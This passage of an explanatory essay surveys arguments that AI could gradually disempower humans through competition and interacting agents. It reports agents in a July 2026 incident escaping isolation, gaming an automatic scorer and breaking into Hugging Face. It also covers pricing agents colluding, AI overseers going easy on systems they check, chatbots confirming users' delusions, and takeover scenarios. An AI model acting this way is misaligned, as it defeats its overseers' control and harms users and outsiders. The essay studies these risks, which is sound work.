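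The neighbouring states of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pose a bigger problem for the premise. Foreigners do most of the work there and make up the great majority of residents, yet the benefits go to citizens. If usefulness made a government responsive, we would expect the reverse. Slavery is a harsher example, because plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them almost no power. Being needed helps people only if they are free to withhold what others need. Citizenship can also protect people who aren't needed much, at least while other citizens run the army and the courts.

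Norway is the exception usually cited to this pattern. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it later put much of the money into a public fund. So oil revenue doesn't have to destroy democracy. But Norwegians have kept working and paying taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a government can do without its people's work and taxes. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the common contrast between Norway and Congo, arguing that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference.

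Larger comparisons haven't settled the matter. Researchers measure oil wealth differently and rely on observational data, so their findings are often hard to compare. Causation may also run the other way, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because few other industries can survive there. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, says that experience in Norway, Chile, Australia and the United States does not support the idea of a resource curse. But he is discussing whether oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing, and a country could avoid that problem and still have an unresponsive government.

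Welfare is better evidence against the premise. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, so a person doesn't have to produce anything to be looked after. Yet the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who already draw a pension. If nobody worked, there would be no such group to speak up for everyone else. However, if machines produced nearly everything, support would cost far less relative to output.

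Elites may also provide some welfare because they fear revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, uses a model based on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which an elite chooses how much to redistribute and the rest of the population either accepts this or revolts. The elite does best by redistributing just enough that revolt isn't worthwhile. No revolt happens in the model, but the threat of one determines how much people receive.

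In this model, people can win concessions from elites without being economically useful, as long as they can threaten revolt. If a government could put down an uprising with machines, revolt would be worth less to the population, and θ would fall. The theory therefore gives some reassurance about unemployment but very little about automated police. It also assumes that elites will make concessions when they must, though it lists exceptions, including Russia before the 1917 revolution, where the autocracy refused.

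### Whether owners have to be useful

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he doesn't think it follows that humanity loses economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have very capable AI invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, which he regards as a serious danger, but some humans would still be in charge.

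One critic in the discussion objected that the reasoning about AI wages would also imply that no company could ever grow, because competition pushes revenue down towards costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't reach the limit, though he thought they would come close. He also took seriously the suggestion that AI systems could blur the line between consumption and business expenses. The economy could then shift towards what AI systems want even if nobody paid them a wage, and taxes on their income wouldn't capture this.

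Kulveit replied that shares and tax revenue reach people only if a state enforces property rights and collects the tax, so people would depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why, since owners already rely on the state completely. A co-author answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might, and without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

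It may also be hard to own the right things. Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that humanity could not live as a rentier class on the output of an AI economy. Kulveit cites it on how hard it is to hold a representative share of an economy during a technological upheaval. The co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another reader pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. They would make some humans richer than others, which is what Davidson predicts.

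Kulveit then questioned whether people who owned things only on paper would control anything. The example was English customs duties, which officials have collected for the crown since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in these duties and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect them in his name, but he now has almost no say in them. A reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne. If AI followed that precedent, the reader argued, it would overthrow a few governments by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover story.

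They also disagreed about whether money controls culture. Davidson thinks people with money would decide which culture succeeds, because they buy it, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He claimed that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as they are. A reader offered a more hopeful comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it because few writers on its side were as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce, so groups that favour human control might compete well with only 1% of the spending on content.

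Davidson is more convincing on whether every human would lose power. Owners who keep their legal rights don't need to be useful, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't explain in much detail how the richest of them would lose control. But his objection applies much less to people who own almost nothing, because they would depend on what owners chose to give them or on what voters could make owners pay.

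### Whether voters have to be useful

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which would have human owners and could be held liable. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and that the remedies for most lost influence are political, since people who keep the vote can regulate companies and redistribute income whether or not they have jobs.

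A pensioner's vote counts the same as an engineer's, but governments might not go on respecting votes. Some critics believe that democracy depends on the economic and military importance of ordinary people. If so, votes would lose their force at about the same time as strikes, and voters would have to secure their share while they still had other leverage. If democracy rests mainly on habit, law and belief, it could last much longer.

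Voters could also lose control of their opinions while keeping the right to vote. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval but can't be sure which policy it will want later. The elite can pay to change what voters prefer. An evenly divided public helps the elite because a small, inexpensive change in opinion can then create a majority for either side. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves the public towards that division faster. If two elites compete, each may prefer to build broad agreement that its rival would find hard to overturn, so competition can increase or reduce polarisation.

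The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that persuasion works if someone pays enough. Still, elections in the model work as they should. The elite needs voters' approval, so it has to care what they think, and it also tries to change their minds.

### Attempts at measurement

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* proposes an index of how economic power moves from workers to the owners of AI. The index is a mathematical function that uses no data about who holds power now.

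*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort that user's view of reality.

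The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest from none to severe. The most common serious problem was severe potential for distorting reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that someone had acted against their values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

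These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. The estimates of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend could be misleading because the mix of people who send feedback may have changed over that year.

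The study also bears only indirectly on Kulveit's argument about whether institutions still respond to people. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through work. Before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will probably compete with people working alone. If those working with AI win and their output doesn't reflect their own values, important work could drift away from what people care about while people are still doing it. The study doesn't test this, because its data come from consumer chats, not firms.

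One result does bear on competition. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation in the feedback data. Developers often use such ratings to train their models, so a company that tried to please its customers could make the problem worse without meaning to. A preference model, which scores answers during training, also sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

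## The argument from interacting AI systems

Critch and Kulveit both worry about people handing work to machines. A third version of the case concerns how those machines then affect one another. Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but a system that behaves well by itself may still do harm when it interacts with thousands of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) surveys these dangers for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its co-authors include Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. The survey excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way from a single system, and therefore sets misalignment aside.

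### How a group can fail

Hammond and colleagues group failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate this, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Although each trained driver followed its own rules correctly, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed twice.

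Conflict, in the survey's broad sense, is any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Examples include war and fishermen emptying a lake. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high or an AI overseer being lenient with the system it is supposed to check.

Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more skill doesn't remove a clash of interests and may help agents exploit it. The survey also argues that capable agents could produce disastrous outcomes even if each were aligned with its owner and their goals were nearly the same. That claim rests largely on theory and doesn't establish how often such outcomes would occur.

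The survey lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Some, such as private information, mostly explain why bargains fail. The conditions important for catastrophe let a local fault spread, reward bad behaviour or give a group abilities its members lack.

Faults can spread between connected agents. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image could corrupt a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of corrupted agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. Agents that react to one another can also form feedback loops. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

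Selection is a slower process. Companies and users keep the agents that do well against other agents, so deceit or aggression could spread without anyone choosing it. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in 2024 by having AI agents play a cooperation game over several generations, with new agents inheriting successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. All three faced the same pressure, so the difference came from the models. This counts against Critch's idea that such processes reach the same outcome whoever takes part, at least in a simple game.

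A group of AI systems can also do things that none of its members can or will do alone. Jones and colleagues combined a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had fewer safeguards. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time. However, the researchers divided the work between the models, as a malicious user might, so the result demonstrates misuse. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a dangerous collective by themselves.

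### Many copies of one model

Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so many agents run on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models can show up in every agent built on it.

Suppose that ten AI systems check a piece of work, and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the ten are copies that respond identically, the chance is still one in ten, so using ten checkers is no better than using one.

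Real systems fall somewhere in between, but even a small overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the protection that independent checkers would give. If 1% of errors fall into a blind spot that all ten share, and their other misses are independent, about one error in a hundred gets past all of them. That is a hundred million times the rate for independent checkers, and adding more checkers would hardly lower it.

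The Gradient Institute article *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, whereas two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The correlation between models' errors was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and choosing models from different companies didn't remove it.

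These figures don't apply directly to the example of the ten checkers, because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They do suggest that a second opinion from another company's model gives less protection than it appears to. Shared errors are also hard to notice, since unanimous agreement looks like confirmation. An advantage of uniformity is that a developer who finds a flaw can correct every copy at once.

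### Prices and shared resources

The best-studied group failure is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level without being told to. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can do this in a simulated market where firms repeatedly set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the profit each price will bring and increasingly chooses the prices with the highest estimates. Undercutting a rival raises profit at first but lowers it later if the rival's program responds by cutting its own price, so a program that plays for long enough can learn not to undercut a high price.

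Adaptive pricing software may also have led to collusion among German petrol stations, many of which adopted it from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The collusion is inferred from those margins, and better demand forecasts might explain part of the rise.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents built on language models. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in their instructions changed how high prices went, and the researchers traced part of this effect to the agents' efforts to avoid a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sold several goods, chose quantities instead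 of prices, and divided the market among themselves.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can harm outsiders while each does what its owner wants, since each seller wants profit and gets it. Pricing software is a much better example of harm without a culprit than the Uber crash, although the customers lose only money.

Agents can also do harm by failing to cooperate. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. They choose how much to take, negotiate, and choose again. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without negotiation, in which the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, the remaining fish double after each catch, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

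Five agents can therefore take 10 units each indefinitely. If each tries to take 11, the stock at the start of successive rounds falls from 100 to 90, 70 and 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake. Agents trying to take 11 units each catch 195 in total, while those taking 10 each catch 600 in total over the full 12 rounds.

According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested in GovSim sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. They add that agents often respond to one another's overfishing by taking more themselves, which speeds up the collapse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives a less structural explanation, attributing most of the failures to the agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of the catch.

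If that is right, smarter models should do better than those in GovSim, which are now more than two years old. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites related experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models sometimes failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), traced the fall to one order. At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of big American companies. The firm used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

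High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. The selling program then responded to the rising trading volume by selling more (CNNMoney, 2010). Its rule in effect treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves. Buyers became scarce, first for the index contracts and then for individual shares. Later studies concluded that the high-frequency programs had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

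The selling program followed its instructions, and the harm came from how it and the other programs responded to one another. A price limit on that order might have prevented the crash that day, but another firm could have set off the same loop with another order.

Regulators changed the market's rules rather than any one program. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, approved the first circuit breakers for individual shares. Exchanges had to pause trading in an S&P 500 share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, as City A.M.'s *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* reported. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said pausing a share on every exchange at once would give buyers and sellers time to trade at rational prices.

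*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) describes the system that the SEC chose two years later to replace these pauses. The system blocks trades outside a moving price band. In the proposal that Compliance Week outlined, the band extended 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes for the most heavily traded shares, and 10% for most others. If a share could not trade within the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in it would stop for five minutes.

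Pauses suit stock markets for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. One regulator oversees all the exchanges, and sudden price falls are easy to measure. A share's price can also return to its old level once trading resumes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

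OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack, including the vast majority of those still exchanging messages at that point, so the other 500 didn't necessarily refuse.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. These findings are approximate because the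 investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

This looks like the kind of case that Hammond and colleagues hadn't found in 2025. The problem was that the agents cooperated very well, sometimes at their own expense, whereas the agents in GovSim failed to cooperate.

It is harder to say whether the incident is evidence of structural risk. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, probably accounted for about 5% of the activity. So the group was mostly copies of one model. If that model tends to cheat when it is stuck, hundreds of copies that are stuck will tend to cheat at the same time. The incident would then be a correlated failure of alignment, and OpenAI could prevent a repeat by training that model differently.

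As with the Uber crash, the result of the one-agent test depends on which agent is considered. Removing any single AI agent would probably have changed little. Agents had opened another channel about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main channel passed its research on to a successor. In this respect, the process was robust and agent-agnostic in Critch's sense. But OpenAI is also an agent, and it could probably have prevented the whole episode with better isolation or different training.

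Competition would be part of the explanation if pressure from rivals had led OpenAI to neglect either of these. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine that question, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. For now, the incident supports the claim that copies of a misaligned model can do together what none could do alone, but not the no-culprit reading, since the agents were doing something OpenAI didn't want.

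### From these harms to catastrophe

A group failure could become an existential catastrophe only if AI systems first gained control of things people can't live without. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, whose systems might escalate against each other. They expect agents to spread to energy management, transport and other critical infrastructure.

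The failure would also have to spread from one part of society to others. The flash crash moved from index contracts to individual shares, and the doctored image moved from agent to agent, but neither is an example of a failure spreading from finance to food or electricity.

People would then have to fail to stop it in time, and the evidence on that is mixed. Traders in 2010 were too slow to prevent the fall, but the Dow Jones index regained about two-thirds of its nearly 1,000-point loss by the end of the day. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned channels in training since May, according to Greenblatt, so by July the company either hadn't noticed the problem or hadn't fixed it.

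Finally, the damage would have to be permanent, and none of these cases is evidence that it would be. Share prices recovered, regulators can act against high petrol prices, and the simulated lake is refilled for each run. Permanent damage would require a failure that destroys something people can't rebuild or leaves the AI systems in control. If the systems kept control against people's will, that would be a takeover by many systems, and misalignment would again be a large part of the explanation.

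## The objection that these stories rely on misalignment or misuse

In 2021 several alignment researchers argued that the Production Web, Critch's story of automated companies that use up what people need to live, is a story about misaligned AI. They did so in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where Critch replied at length. If they are right, competition may explain why someone released the fatal systems, but misalignment still caused the catastrophe.

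### Why an aligned company would stop serving its owners

Vanessa Kosoy thought the systems in the story were misaligned in the usual sense, because they didn't serve the people who owned and used them. She accepted that a world of many AI systems might need research of its own. Systems loyal to different people could settle into arrangements that are worse for all those people. Aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, in which case they would need to be safe without losing much performance. She suspected that aligned systems would therefore need a head start. But she didn't find either problem in the story as Critch told it.

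Paul Christiano asked how a company could lose the aim of benefiting shareholders if every machine in it has that aim. An aligned company would still automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then pay its owners or spend the money as they wished. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, he would expect aligned systems to work as hard at securing them as they do at building factories.

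Critch's wording gave the critics some support. In his story, the companies' "true objectives" are opaque parameters left over from training, which Christiano took as a plain statement that the companies are misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use Christiano's word.

Another reader gave a better answer to the question about shareholders, pointing out that raising the value of a company's shares is different from benefiting the people who hold them. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor whose shares the same person owns. An AI system could serve such a company faithfully and still harm its owners.

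That gap is real, but it does not easily explain extinction. Many people would accept some pollution in exchange for a large dividend, but they would gain nothing from a higher share price if they died. The owners would let a company cause extinction only if they were unaware of the danger, unable to change the company's instructions, or convinced that changing them at one company would make no difference.

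### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch complained that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch thought of it as a quantity, and he considered it unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as exactly 1. The number 1 is still 1 when raised to the millionth power, but 0.9999 becomes almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

One way to interpret the sum is that a company's AI makes a million independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going against its owners' wishes. It will make about 100 bad decisions, and almost certainly at least one. But companies run by people also make plenty of bad decisions and recover from nearly all of them. Only irreversible ones matter for extinction. If one bad decision in a million is irreversible, the chance that the AI never makes an irreversible one is 99.99%.

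The arithmetic is more worrying when errors build on each other. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* later imagined an AI system that truthfully offers to build a successor that has a 90% chance of being aligned and, if aligned, will beat the competition. An owner under pressure might agree. After seven such steps, the chance that every successor was aligned is only 48%. In this story, the first system does what its owner wants and the owner takes the risk because of rivalry, but the system that finally does the damage is still misaligned.

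Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he objected that the companies in the story aren't even approximately aligned with their shareholders, who by the end receive nothing.

### Boards that stop checking

Critch then described how alignment could weaken without any system disobeying. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement (Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle).

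Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment. He argued that a system is misaligned if it keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, or if it behaves well only when someone can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to the owner's death.

Critch's account explains why a board might stop approving decisions one by one, but not why it would stop hearing about the largest dangers. A short yearly warning that the company's present course will kill its directors would take almost no time or money, and an aligned system could tell without a meeting that the directors would want to know.

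One participant suspected that Critch and Christiano had different ideas of how hard the checks were. If one team could do a check in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned to start with. If a check took a large part of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. Critch's argument therefore depends on checks that are easy for people but too slow for a company whose rivals decide in seconds. Such checks may well exist for routine business. It is less plausible that a drift towards extinction would escape every slower, occasional check, unless the drift were hard to see even for the systems taking part in it.

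### Harm when every part satisfies its user

Critch's most general reply was that each part of the production web could satisfy the people who deal with it while the web as a whole destroys them. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges within A, and its automated companies make A more productive. A begins to threaten B, so B allows a similar group to grow. Each change is too small to make the leaders of A and B negotiate limits. Each group helps its own side keep up, and together the groups displace both cultures. Critch compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by a choice that hurts both if both make it.

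Christiano asked why the group that cared only about efficiency would win, since people who value human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy or fund the efficient group, and that groups with a simple shared goal cooperate more easily.

So Christiano asked for an example. Suppose that American and Chinese widget makers worked together better than their two countries did. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Competition should therefore favour firms that look after their own profits over firms that sacrifice profit to raise total production. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that cared about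 their owners could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why companies that put production first would cooperate better.

The prisoner's dilemma itself is sound. In the model of layoffs described earlier, every firm automates to benefit its owners, and all the owners end up poorer without any misaligned AI. But owners have a much stronger reason to seek an agreement when they face death than when they face lower profits. The general reply therefore works only if owners who know their lives are at stake still fail to reach an agreement.

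### How much influence human spending costs

Christiano also tried to estimate how large an advantage a company or country could gain by pursuing only power, ignoring human needs and investing the money people would otherwise spend on living. He thought the advantage was tiny.

The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. If the world saves 99% of its income and one person saves 95%, that person's wealth grows at 95/99 of the world's rate. When the world's wealth has grown by a factor of G, the person's has grown by a factor of G^(95/99), so their share has been multiplied by G^(95/99 − 1), or about G^(−0.04).

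After 10,000-fold growth, the person still has about 69% of their original share and is about 6,900 times richer. Christiano roughly estimated that the share would fall by about half over that period. On these assumptions, halving the share would take about 28-million-fold growth, so the exact calculation supports his argument more strongly than his estimate did.

The result depends on modest spending. Someone who saved only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share after 10,000-fold growth, though they would still be about 100 times richer.

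The timing of the competition also matters. In a later discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of the world's output, and another objected that a life as comfortable as today's would cost closer to 100%. Today's output would be only 0.01% of the total after 10,000-fold growth, but still 10% after tenfold growth. Critch agreed that supporting people is cheap in the long run, but he expected ruthless companies and countries to gain their advantage early, when the cost is highest.

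The assumption of equal returns may be the weakest. If keeping people in charge slows decisions and lowers the return by a tenth, the person who saves 95% keeps about 28% of their original share instead of 69%. If it lowers the return by a fifth, they keep about 12%. Critch's boards give up their meetings to avoid this loss, and Christiano's calculation leaves it out. Christiano would answer that an aligned system can invest as quickly as any other and ask its owners only how to use the proceeds.

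The calculation also assumes that property is secure. If a company can stop paying its owners, or a state can seize their shares, careful saving won't protect the owners. Taxes could help people who spend more, since governments typically move far more money from high savers to low savers than the calculation requires. Countries competing to attract companies might cut taxes, but Christiano expected this to shift wealth even more slowly.

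The calculation also assumes peace. A bloc that spent less on its people could use a modest lead to conquer one that spent more, so a difference too small to matter in a market might decide a war. Christiano thought the most obvious ways for competition to do harm were insecure property, a race for resources in space and war between such blocs. He said that if these were the concern, Critch should discuss the treaties that would prevent them. The order in which companies automate, which is the main thing that varies between Critch's stories, would matter little.

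### Honest advisers and a few governments

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, considered what governments would do if AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie blatantly to their owners about the coming extermination of humanity. Superintelligent advisers would then tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI was likely to kill them along with everyone else. Those powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons.

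Within a country, the advisers would help officials find and stop any company or AI product that tried to overthrow the state. Internationally, Shulman thought the governments able to force a slowdown were few enough to strike a bargain, and rich enough to pay heavily for safety and stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to handle AI more as they have handled nuclear weapons than climate change. He therefore thought that aligning individual AI systems reasonably well would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

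Kosoy made a related argument about bargaining. If researchers knew how to align one system with one user, they could ask such systems to design others that cooperate well. Even uncooperative systems would have some reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same. She wanted more research on this, but thought it plausible that solving single-system alignment would largely solve cooperation too.

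The argument that aligned advisers would prevent a race is strongest when disaster is nearly certain. A government that knows racing will kill its own leaders has nothing to gain by racing, whatever its rival does. But if racing adds a 5% chance of extinction and gives the winner lasting dominance, some leaders would race even after an honest adviser told them both facts. The teams in the 2013 model know that skipping precautions can ruin everyone, and they skip them anyway. Shulman himself conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

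The teams in that model can't make binding agreements, however, and AI might make such agreements easier. In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, the American and Chinese systems design a new AI together, mainly to enforce a treaty between them. This purpose takes precedence over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Each government would have to trust the new system, which makes alignment even more important. Each would also need to be confident that its rival had no other powerful system in reserve.

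Shulman's argument also requires power to stay in few hands. He acknowledged that this would change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before anyone could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* examines a world in which several groups of humans each control a superintelligence. It concludes that people could survive, though not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a small number of systems.

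In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how trustworthy AI advisers could change government more broadly, including how they might have let the world avoid COVID-19. Leaders would have to consult them and act on unwelcome answers. Critch assumes in the story of the two cultures that the danger grows too gradually to make leaders negotiate. Good forecasts would make negotiation more likely, since an adviser could warn of the final result long before any single step looked alarming. Leaders who had built their economies on automation might still prefer an adviser that reassured them, and the ratings from Claude's users suggest that ordinary people have a similar weakness.

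Shulman said that competitive pressure was the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He accepted much of the competition reading but objected to the idea that the catastrophe would happen even if each system served its owner well.

### The same objection to gradual disempowerment

Ryan Greenblatt raised the objection again when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025, and cited Kosoy and Christiano. He doubted that humans as a whole would lose power if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost. Directors and shareholders would ask their AI how a proposed change would affect their position, and would reject one that left them powerless. Ordinary selfishness would be enough to make them do this, without any coordination. Greenblatt was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else.

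Kulveit answered that companies and states deploy most AI, and that these institutions serve people less well than they appear to. Even prime ministers and chief executives spend much of their time doing what their institutions require, often believing that they chose it themselves. He doubted that today's AI systems are aligned with individual people, or that anyone is seriously trying to make them so. He imagined someone asking an honest AI about disempowerment. The AI would answer that only a massive reform of government would prevent it, then say it couldn't legally help destabilise the government and offer mental health advice instead.

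This shows that "aligned with its owner" is ambiguous. If the owner is a company, an AI could be loyal to the company's rules and procedures while acting against what every director privately wants. Greenblatt answered that directors choose what the AI should be loyal to, and few would make it loyal to a mission statement rather than to themselves. That seems right for people who control a company outright, but it is less convincing for a large bureaucracy, where no official has the authority to make that choice for the whole organization.

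Steven Byrnes questioned an inference Christiano relied on, that if a user ends up unhappy or dead, the AI didn't follow the user's preferences. People's preferences conflict, and someone who wants to be safe in 20 years may also want to avoid upheaval now or keep a cherished belief. An AI that respects the second wish is still following the user's preferences, even if the result is terrible. Byrnes used the phrase "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" for the idea that an AI that gives people what they want won't supply judgement they lack. Developers could build AI that gives more weight to considered preferences, but it would change people's minds by design. People would then no longer be fully in control, and developers would have to get it right the first time.

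A partial answer is that some people will listen to good advice. If they are as well equipped as anyone else, they can keep their share of influence while those who ignore the advice lose theirs. This would prevent humanity as a whole from losing power, but if only 1% of people listened, the other 99% would still lose their influence.

A defender of the paper gave a simpler version of the argument from competition. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and the one with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Team A will probably win, and its humans will no longer be in control.

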